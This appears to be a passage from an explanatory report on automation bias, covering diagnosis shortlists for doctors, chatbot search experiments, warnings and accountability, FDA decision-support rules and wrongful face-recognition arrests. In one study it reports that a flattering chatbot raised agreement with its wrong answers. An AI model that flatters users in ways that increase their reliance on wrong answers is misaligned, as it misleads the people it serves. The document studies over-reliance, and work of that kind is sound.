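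The list had 17 diagnoses on average, in random order. It is a shortlist because it leaves out most diseases, but it is too long and neutral to work as advice. Doctors in the early group had to keep it on the screen for at least 20 seconds before they could question the patient. Doctors in the late group first gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of the diseases that their questions had not ruled out, and could change their diagnosis.

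Doctors without a list diagnosed 63% of cases correctly, compared with 69% for those given the list early and 65% for those given it late. Only the early list gave a significant improvement. If the early list works equally well elsewhere, about one patient in 17 would get a correct diagnosis because of it, though the confidence interval runs from one in 9 to one in 146. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, and a reminder should help most in cases like these.

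The list always included the right diagnosis, so the trial did not test what happens when a patient's disease is missing from it. A doctor could easily think that a list of 17 plausible diseases is complete.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 family doctors saw actors playing patients in a mock clinic. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 49.5% without the software to 58.3% with it, while consultation length and the number of tests ordered stayed about the same. This version of the software listed common diseases first and reordered the list as the doctor recorded symptoms.

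All the doctors used the software in their second session, so practice could have contributed to the gain. The researchers found no significant improvement within either session. But they estimated that the odds of a correct diagnosis rose 10% with each patient in the first session, and if that rise were real and continued, it would be enough to produce the whole gain. The 2014 trial doesn't have this problem, because it compared separate groups.

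Neither experiment shows how the lists help. The doctors in the 2014 trial did not gather more information when they had a list, which counts against the obvious explanation that lists make doctors less sure of their first idea and more willing to look further. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation directly in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. In two experiments, with 194 and 248 family doctors, a list did not reliably lower doctors' certainty, make them search more or lead them to change their diagnosis.

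In the second experiment, doctors who had seen a list rated neutral facts about the patient as supporting their own first diagnosis more strongly (5.8 out of 10, against 5.5 without a list). Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that doctors looked for their own diagnosis among the suggestions and felt confirmed when they found it.

Doctors in these two experiments wrote down a diagnosis before they saw the list, whereas the early group in the 2014 trial read the list before they had to name one. The late list in that trial also came after doctors had given a diagnosis, and it too had little effect. A list of possibilities may help only doctors who haven't yet settled on an answer, and mainly reassure those who have.

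## One answer or several from chatbots and search engines

A doctor can ask a chatbot for the most likely diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or the evidence for and against one diagnosis, such as sarcoidosis. The same program can therefore work as a single-answer aid, a shortlist aid or a descriptive aid. It usually gives one answer in fluent prose.

A prediction set draws on a fixed set of labels, but a chatbot can write almost anything, so a list of three diagnoses from a chatbot has no known coverage. The answer may also change when someone asks again. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, mention that ChatGPT sometimes named Japan and sometimes Hong Kong as the country with the highest life expectancy. They compared 60 pairs of answers to the same or closely related questions and found that some pairs gave different main answers, but the most common difference was only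 in wording. Readers can easily tell apart the diagnoses on a shortlist, such as tuberculosis and lung cancer, but they may have to study two paragraphs from a chatbot to find out whether they disagree.

Checking a chatbot's answer also means leaving the conversation. A radiologist who doubts an aid can look at the scan on the same screen, whereas someone who doubts a chatbot has to open another page and find the relevant passage. That may take only seconds, but the task doesn't require it.

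### Comparing cars with a chatbot

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to choose vehicles for an imaginary delivery business. Each of five tasks offered two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space for its length. One group used an ordinary search engine, which returned links. The other typed questions into a tool that wrote answers using the language model GPT-3.5.

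The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the last task because the tool tended to get its cargo space wrong, mixing up the figures for seats up and seats folded down.

| | Ordinary search | Language-model tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |
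| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |

People with the tool took about half as long and were just as accurate on the first four tasks. On the last task, fewer than half of them chose the right car.

Of the 51 people with the tool, 27 received a wrong answer, and all 27 chose the wrong car, so over-reliance among those who saw the error was 100%. None of them asked again about either car or either measurement. The 24 who chose the right car (47%) had received accurate answers and never saw the error.

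Whether people saw the error depended on how they asked. Most of those who asked once and got a wrong answer had pasted in the question from the task, while those who asked once and got a right answer had tended to rewrite it. The 11 people who made four or more queries all got accurate answers. They had probably asked for one measurement at a time and worked out the ratio themselves, using the tool as a descriptive aid rather than a single-answer one. The experiment can't show that asking this way is generally safer, because people chose how to ask and the error concerned one figure for one car.

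The experiment also can't show how a shortlist would have done, because a page of links lists sources rather than options, and both groups chose between the same two cars. The last task had no trap for the search engine, so it shows what people do with a wrong answer, not which kind of search is more accurate. The researchers ran the experiment in 2023, and current models are much more capable, but people may be no better at noticing the mistakes that remain. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, even though many people with the tool had just received a wrong answer.

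*How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, describes a larger experiment in which 1,503 Americans chose the best of three smartphones or theme parks. They used either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool and could visit other websites. According to the summary in *The Decision to Verify*, the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than the Google users and did no worse. Visiting fewer websites does little harm when the chatbot's answer is right.

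### Marking doubtful figures

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues gave 120 people a language-model tool and varied only how it displayed the figures in its answers. One group saw plain text. Another saw figures in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third saw the red but not the green. On the task where the tool was likely to give wrong figures, 26% of people chose the right car with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone.

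The colour highlighting prompted more people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 2 of the 19 who saw plain text asked a meaningful follow-up question. Among those who saw highlighting, 5 of 24 did so on the task where the figures were mostly right, and 15 of 31 on the task where they were often wrong.

A second answer from the same tool is not independent evidence. It helped here because the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query in that task except the first. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake. It may also assign a high probability to a wrong figure, and a green highlight would then make the error more convincing.

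### Several answers that disagree

A second answer from the same chatbot can be useful if it contradicts the first, because the user learns that at least one of them is wrong. Lee and colleagues asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. People gave their own answer, then read one, two or three AI-written passages, each of which named either the United Kingdom (the right answer) or Germany. They could not search elsewhere, so the experiment measured how they weighed the passages, not whether they checked them.

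People who read contradictory passages rated the AI's ability lower. The effect on comprehension is less clear, because average scores on three questions about the passages were similar whether or not the passages agreed. Contradiction was associated with higher scores only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct and which came first. In separate analyses, this association appeared with two passages but not with three. Some people who read three passages chose the answer that appeared twice.

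The scoring also counted the UK as the right answer, whichever answer the passages gave. Someone who read one passage that gave Germany as the answer and reported it accurately lost marks, so the "comprehension" score partly measures whether people picked the true answer.

The researchers also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the one given in most of the passages. The table leaves out people who read one passage for each country, since they had no majority to follow.

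| Passages | Began with a wrong answer, switched to the UK | Began with the UK, switched to Germany |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When the passages agreed, about 95% of people changed their answers, whether the passages were right or wrong. When one passage contradicted the others, about 70% did, whether the majority was right or wrong. Contradiction seems to have made people keep their first answers more often without making them better at telling which passage was right. The numbers are small, but they don't fit well with the idea that contradiction mainly improves judgement.

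Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. They suggest that contradictions encourage people to examine the text critically, and some participants reported stopping to compare the passages. Others chose the more fluent passage, or the one that matched what they already believed.

Two matching answers can be worse than one if they share a mistake. All seven people who had correctly named the UK and then read two passages about Germany changed their answer to Germany. Asking a chatbot again therefore protects the user only if its errors vary between tries.

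Lee and colleagues also used their data to estimate the effect of extra passages from more accurate AIs. Two passages improved comprehension at every accuracy level from 50% to 98%, and the gain grew with accuracy. Contradictions between passages can't explain that pattern, because at 98% accuracy, if errors were independent, only about 4% of pairs would contain one right and one wrong passage. Reading the same correct information twice may have helped. The data come from a single question about Nobel prizes, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

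### A summary above its sources

Search engines and online shops often display one AI-written summary above the many sources it draws on. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters which people read first. They asked 278 people how they felt about four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, and how likely they were to buy each one for a friend. Everyone started with a product description, then some saw the AI summary followed by customer reviews, while others saw the reviews first. The researchers reversed the verdicts of some real summaries, so the summary and the reviews sometimes conflicted.

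The summary had more influence when people saw it before the reviews. Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two conflicted, people's opinions ended up closer to the reviews. Negative summaries changed opinions more than positive ones.

People consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. Asking users which source they relied on may therefore understate the effect of a summary. None of the products was a right or wrong choice, so the experiment measures influence and not over-reliance. Participants also had to see the reviews, whereas a shopper can stop after reading the summary.

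### Doubt, checking and reliance

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reviews research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and staff. It separates doubt, checking and reliance, which many studies conflate. Doubt means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. A customer may doubt a chatbot's answer about a refund and act on it anyway, or reject it without checking it.

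Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review's main table measure reliance. Only six examine checking and two examine doubt.

People relied less on wrong answers when the display included cited sources or noticeable contradictions. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, though few studies have tried it.

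### Who leaves the conversation to check

*The Decision to Verify* gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot's answer was already on the page, and it was right for three of the six. People could check it against any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

About 28% of people never opened another source, and on any one question, 36% to 38% opened none. Most of those who checked used ordinary websites. People tended to open a website for every question or for none, with 82 doing so for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. About 59% never consulted another AI source, such as a different chatbot or a search engine's AI summary. The chatbot's answers included links, but these made up only about 1% of the ordinary pages people opened.

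People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to open an ordinary website when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but low trust in chatbots was a stronger predictor. The researchers treat trust as an attitude people already had, but they measured it after the questions. Checking may have caused some of the low trust, if people who checked kept finding mistakes.

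People who checked a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had picked questions on which online sources conflict. For the mirror question, the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, and several websites make the same mistake, so a person could open one of them and take it as confirmation.

People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate overall. But they did no better on questions where they consulted more of these sources than usual, so they may just have been better at this kind of question.

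People may check less often in everyday use. Each question page had a web search button that encouraged people to check. Most recruits also dropped out when they learned they had to install the browser extension, so those who stayed may not be typical chatbot users.

Half the participants had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with a neutral chatbot did, but were about as likely to open another source. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained how they had decided what to trust.

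In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with a chatbot's answers, which a log of opened pages doesn't show. They planted errors in the answers and recorded clicks, scrolling and typing while 77 people used the chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. People who let more errors through tended to skip the task details, paste whole passages and keep returning to the chatbot. Some hesitated over an error, asked the chatbot about it and then accepted it.

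People who let fewer errors through tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they pasted. People could not finish within the time limits without the chatbot, which probably encouraged copying.

### Medical questions

A patient may benefit little from a chatbot that can identify the right diagnosis. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what care to seek. They identified the relevant conditions less often than the models alone did, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. A more accurate model would not necessarily close the gap with the models' performance alone, because some of the loss occurs in the interaction between the model and the user.

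The review *The Decision to Verify* describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions checked less when they had access to an AI. Web searches reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it. In another experiment covered by the review, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard warning that it can make mistakes did not significantly affect how much of its advice they took.

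None of these experiments, nor any other study in the review's table, compares one diagnosis with a list. The other studies vary features such as warnings, sources and explanations, but not the number of answers. The trials of diagnosis lists with British family doctors are more relevant, but the list in the most successful trial always contained the right disease, and a doctor who asks a chatbot for five possible diagnoses can't be sure of that.

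### Writing a plan before asking

Chatbots can also comment on a user's own reasoning, which was hard for software that couldn't handle ordinary prose. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built two investment assistants on the same language model. RecommendAI suggests funds to buy or sell when the user presses a button. ExtendAI requires the user to write a plan with reasons, then inserts comments into it, for example about funds that overlap. The researchers instructed ExtendAI to avoid recommending specific funds.

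Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, used both assistants in random order to manage an imaginary portfolio. They could choose from 31 funds.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 8.6 | 17.5 |
| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Increase in number of countries held | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

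People looked at more funds with ExtendAI, probably because they had to write a plan and not because of the comments. On average, they started trading within two minutes of receiving the comments. The pilots who sketched their own routes also thought harder about the weather than those who started from the computer's route.

It is less clear that ExtendAI led to better investments. Portfolios were spread across slightly more countries with ExtendAI, but the balance between industries improved slightly more with RecommendAI. Both differences are small compared with the variation between people, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

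Many people who used RecommendAI were confident in their decisions but then unhappy with the results. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of over-reliance, or that people felt less responsible for their decisions and blamed the AI for bad results.

It is also hard to tell which assistant had more influence, because the figures for the two measure different things. With RecommendAI, 45% of trades matched a suggestion, and with ExtendAI, 23% of trades differed from the user's written plan. Users might also have bought a recommended fund anyway, or changed a plan for their own reasons.

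Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Those who liked recommendations found them easier to act on, while others felt shut out of the decision. One admitted following RecommendAI's instructions without much thought. Another found RecommendAI more work because he had to check every suggestion, whereas he only needed to glance at comments on his own plan.

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team tested how AI affected four common biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, among 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Some participants had no AI, some could click for advice, some saw advice automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce bias, but how well it worked depended on both its design and the bias.

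Timing also mattered in the investment study. People who were still making up their minds reported getting more from ExtendAI's comments than people who had already worked out a full plan. Some of those with a full plan found only reassurance, and one realised afterwards that he had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy.

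## Instructions, accountability and rules about who must check

ExtendAI gave feedback only after investors had written a plan, so they had to think first. Most organisations rely on the weaker approach of telling people to check an aid's output, or holding them responsible for the result, and expecting them to check.

### Telling people to check

*Automation*, Skitka's research report for NASA, describes a direct test of such an instruction. In a simple flight simulation, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that told them when to press buttons in response to gauges and map positions. The instructors explained that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Six times, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the students could have caught by checking the gauges or map.

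One group of students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, while a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about the errors people tend to make with automated aids and how to avoid them. Half the students in each group saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

On average, students who were allowed to check followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, those required to check followed 3.31, and those who had learned about typical errors followed 2.59. Neither the on-screen prompt nor having a partner had a detectable effect. None of the interventions reduced omission errors.

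Skitka reports that the training about errors worked significantly better than either the "can check" or the "must check" instruction. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations supports its advantage over "can check", but its advantage over "must check" is less certain. The "can" and "must" groups differed by 0.53 errors, with a margin of error of about 0.9, so the order to check may have helped a little or not at all. Even the best group followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, although the evidence against them was on the same screen.

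### Making people answer for the result

Accountability has worked better than a bare instruction, at least with students. An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), cited in *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the aid more and made fewer errors than participants who were not accountable.

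*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who identified enemies in simulated combat. Students made more errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80%, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Accountability had less effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability did not significantly affect their performance. This may be because airline pilots already feel accountable for everything they do in a cockpit.

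*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that students and pilots who saw themselves as accountable verified the automation more. In an earlier experiment with the flight simulation, Skitka found that students who felt the aid had taken over some of their responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66.

These correlations don't show that an employer can increase checking by making people feel more accountable. Careful people may both feel accountable and check more. The students in Skitka's experiment also answered the questions afterwards, so some may have been describing how they had just behaved.

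### A warning about errors and a reminder of responsibility

Kupfer and colleagues measured both participants' sense of duty and their checking, which few studies do. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

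A control group learned only how the dashboard worked. A warned group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

People in the responsibility group agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the law, averaging 3.50 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 in the control group. Yet the software recorded no significant increase in the time they spent, their clicks or the pages they opened. The survey statement combines a feeling with a claim about behaviour, so it does not measure felt duty alone. The result does show that people can report checking out of duty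 without checking measurably more than others.

The warning had some effect on behaviour. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of 15.2 detail pages about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading transcripts of the applicants' chats with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. But only four of the 18 comparisons with the control group were significant, and warned participants spent less time than the control group on the main profile pages for both jobs.

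Warned participants also chose no better than the control group. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for the second. One reason may be that the warned participants' extra reading for the second job was of transcripts, which could not have exposed the dashboard's errors. Those errors were visible in the profiles and their detail pages. Warned participants still rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs.

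Kupfer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the responsibility message failed. The more convincing one is that people in a laboratory expect someone to evaluate them anyway, so a paragraph about responsibility adds little. The other is that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. That doesn't fit well, because the group given the message expected to explain its reasoning, and in the 2000 experiment accountability for accuracy did help.

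The two messages also give people different reasons to check. A warning about errors makes users think the output is more likely to be wrong, whereas a reminder of responsibility makes a mistake matter more to them without suggesting that one is likely. Skitka's training, like the warning, described what tends to go wrong. Information about errors therefore looks more promising than a reminder of responsibility alone, although Kupfer and colleagues found that it can lead to more checking without better decisions.

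The researchers also varied how far the dashboard condensed its data. Half the participants saw a single matching percentage for each applicant, and the other half separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People with the single percentage spent less time on the overview screen (106 seconds compared with 181 for the first job), but they looked at the other pages just as much and chose equally good applicants. Kupfer and colleagues advise designers to avoid highly condensed scores, although they found only that such scores didn't help, not that they did harm.

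### Judging before seeing the advice

An organisation can also have people form their own view before the aid gives its answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, and the main analysis included 218 of them.

Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that this student was not engaged. The panel thought silence alone was poor evidence of low engagement.

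One group recorded an answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Another saw the advice together with the scenario, answered, and could then reread the scenario and change the answer. The advice was good for six scenarios and misleading for six.

| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied both parts of misleading advice | 25.8% | 46.8% |
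| Right answer, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Making their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice protected trainees when that advice was misleading. They did about as well as a separate group without AI, while trainees who saw the misleading advice first did worse than that group. The prompt to reread the scenario didn't reverse the harm from seeing the advice first, which fits the weak effect of Skitka's "Verify" prompt.

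Judging first may also make people cling to their own answer when the advice is good, but the size of this loss is less certain. The observed loss was only one percentage point. If that is the true figure, judging first gives more right answers whenever more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. But the confidence interval also includes a loss of roughly 12 points, which would raise the threshold to about 43%. Yan says the study was not designed to show that the two orders work equally well when the advice is good.

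The experiment also doesn't show why the order mattered. Trainees who judged first may have read the scenario more carefully, or they may have had an answer of their own to compare with the advice. The advice was fixed text. GPT-4 drafted it, the researcher revised it, and the panel that set the right answers reviewed it. In a hospital, doctors in a hurry could enter any diagnosis just to make the advice appear.

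### Alarms that ask for a check

People who must check everything will spend most of their effort on outputs that are right. A graded alarm shows which outputs need checking most. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey) compared a graded alarm with an ordinary one. Sixty people ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system tested containers of the finished product.

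The ordinary system had one kind of alert, a red alarm. The graded system gave a red alarm when a fault was very likely and an amber warning when it was only possible. Each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, but the graded system divided them into 16 alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 warnings.

When people could inspect a container before repairing it, those with the ordinary system inspected after 92% of alarms. Those with the graded system inspected after 92% of amber warnings but only 37% of red alarms. After a red alarm, they usually repaired the container at once. Both groups made about equally few mistakes with the containers, and people with the graded system completed more orders.

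The graded system therefore saved effort without a measurable loss of accuracy. But inspecting a container took one click and settled the question, whereas a second look at a chest scan often leaves doubt. The system also correctly marked which of its alerts were doubtful. If an aid gave high confidence ratings to its wrong answers, people would be less likely to check its worst errors.

The graded system reduced mistakes when people could not inspect the containers. People using it obeyed 99% of red alarms and 31% of amber warnings, whereas people using the ordinary system obeyed about two-thirds of its alarms. A follow-up, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk), found that people made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels of alert and the most with an ordinary alarm.

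Grading does not always help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of managing uncrewed vehicles, information about the automation's confidence did not make people more accurate or faster. The researchers point out that people in the alarm experiments were also doing another task. Someone with only one task may have time to consider every piece of advice and gain little from knowing where to look first.

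### The US rule on lists and single outputs

US law on medical software depends partly on whether an aid gives one answer or several. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports the decisions of health professionals. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor;
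- it works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations.

The law's last condition is that the software must be intended for "enabling such health care professional to independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that professionals do not rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

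The number of options matters for the third condition. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the FDA's 2022 guidance, which classed software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options". A program could therefore qualify for the exemption if it listed three treatments, but not if it named only the best one.

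The FDA relaxed this in new guidance on 6 January 2026, then replaced that guidance on 29 January. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a specific output or directive still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices (a policy called enforcement discretion). Lists of options, including ranked lists, can still qualify for the full exemption.

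The FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of similar programs.

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still regulates | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Type of data |
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and other facts | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours | Urgency |
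| Recommends one type of care for chronic low back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Names one diagnosis from symptoms and test results when others are highly improbable | Makes a definitive diagnosis from images or signals | Type of data |

An aid that reads a chest scan is therefore a device whether it shows one diagnosis or three. A program that works from the radiologist's written report could be exempt if it listed lung cancer, tuberculosis and sarcoidosis, and might qualify for enforcement discretion if it named only one of them.

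The FDA expects automation bias to be worse in an emergency because people have too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, since a doctor who can't review the basis for a recommendation in time has to rely on it. In their presentation on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of an alarm for sepsis or stroke, which remains a device even if it uses only ordinary medical records.

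### Artificial choices

Critics of the 2022 rule objected that it forced developers to offer artificial choices. If guidelines supported only one treatment, a developer could avoid regulation by adding weaker ones to make a list. The photograph-labelling experiment partly supports this objection, because extra labels misled some people when the single answer was right.

The new policy removes the incentive to pad a list, but it depends on someone deciding that only one option is appropriate, and an aid can get that wrong. If a program gives lung cancer as the only plausible diagnosis for a patient with sarcoidosis, the single answer looks justified because the program has wrongly dismissed the alternatives.

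Gonzalez and Newberger welcome some of the changes but find the new policy confusing. They ask why the FDA didn't decide that such software meets the third condition, and note that enforcement discretion is easier to withdraw. They point out that a prediction for the next 24 hours needs review, but that the FDA doesn't say how far ahead a prediction must be to avoid it. The agency made the changes without inviting public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, because risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm patients if nobody has validated them properly.

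### Does the evidence support the distinction?

The 2022 rule treated a list as support for a professional's judgement and a single output as a possible replacement for it. The experiments only weakly support this distinction. In the battle simulation, wrong advice did harm both in a ranked list and as a single answer, yet the FDA accepts ranked lists. In the photograph experiment, people were more likely to search further when given one answer than when given a list.

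The old rule treated risk scores even more oddly. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, the 2022 guidance counted a risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which made any program that gave one a device. But a score is a descriptive aid, and people in the crisis-line experiment followed descriptive flags less than explicit advice. If the concern is automation bias, it makes little sense to regulate a score more strictly than a ranked list of treatments. Either can still mislead doctors if it is badly validated.

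The condition on independent review is more important, but it covers what the software allows rather than what doctors do. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the program works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the program show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing information. These steps make checking possible, but in the life-support experiment 11 students opened every reading they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis. Written reasons also made tutors more likely to accept an AI's wrong verdicts.

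The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether their software meets this condition in use. Such a test would be more informative if it included some wrong recommendations and measured how many the doctors caught. A test that only checked whether doctors could find and understand the explanation would miss the students' problem.

The reasoning about urgent decisions has better support. Pathologists gave an AI's estimate more weight when they had only ten seconds, although they did not overturn correct judgements more often. Regulation still allows aids for emergencies, where a good recommendation may be especially valuable, but they must meet the FDA's requirements for devices. This is reasonable if doctors will have little chance to catch the software's mistakes.

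### A face match as a lead

Many US police departments have a rule that a match from face-recognition software is only an investigative lead, and that officers need other evidence before they arrest anyone. The rule makes sense because the software's candidate lists often lack the right person, and reviewers often pick someone anyway.

Officers have not always heeded warnings that a face-search match is not a positive identification. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. The Michigan State Police had run a face search on an image from the shop's security video and sent Detroit a report with his driver's licence photograph. The report stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Detectives put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. Police held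 him for about 30 hours for a theft he had not committed.

The detectives could say that they had sought confirmation, but the contractor had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the security video used for the match. Asking her whether Williams looked like the man in the video repeated the software's comparison and added no independent evidence.

A real eyewitness can have a similar problem, because face-recognition software searches for people who look like the suspect. The witness may well pick the person it finds, even if that person is innocent. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search and the victim's choice of her photograph from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

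*The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this violated the department's own policy. The newspaper could examine only departments that kept and released detailed records. Its findings show that written rules can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many matches officers investigated properly or dropped.

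When Detroit settled a lawsuit with Williams in 2024, it agreed to more specific rules. Police there may not arrest someone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence against a person before putting that person in a line-up. These rules are easier to enforce than a general duty to verify, because a supervisor or a court can ask what the evidence was and when the police obtained it.

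### Explaining a rejection but not an acceptance

A rule can also make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend what officials should do about people who may face removal from the country. In November 2024, *The Guardian* reported, based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. The Home Office replied that an official reviews every recommendation and makes the decision.

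An official who disagrees with the advice has more to do than one who agrees. This extra work acts as a penalty for disagreeing, which can lead people to accept advice they doubt and makes checking less worthwhile.

Requiring staff to explain why they overruled an aid can stop careless or prejudiced rejections, and the explanations show developers where the software may be wrong. If the aid is usually right and staff often reject its good advice, the rule could improve decisions on average.

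But supervisors get a poor picture of the errors if they read only explanations of rejections. In the invented example of 100 cases at the start, users made 24 mistakes. They accepted a wrong answer in 15 cases, and in nine they rejected the aid's answer and ended up wrong. A supervisor who read every explanation of a rejection would review 13 cases and find at most nine of the mistakes. The other 15 would be among the 87 accepted answers, which users didn't have to explain.

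An employer could ask officials for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the aid, or for a written reason in a random sample of cases, regardless of the decision. Either would remove the penalty for disagreement. But officials might soon start pasting in standard phrases, and participants in Kupfer and colleagues' study did not check more when they expected to explain their reasoning.

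### Human oversight in European law

European Union law has two main sets of provisions on this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Kupfer and colleagues told participants in their responsibility group that Article 22 obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, but the article gives a right to the applicant and doesn't specify how thoroughly a recruiter must check.

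The word "solely" could make the right easy to avoid, since an employer could have someone approve each output without reading it. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Whether the right applies then depends on how much the person deciding relies on the output, which is closer to what the experiments measure than whether a human took part.

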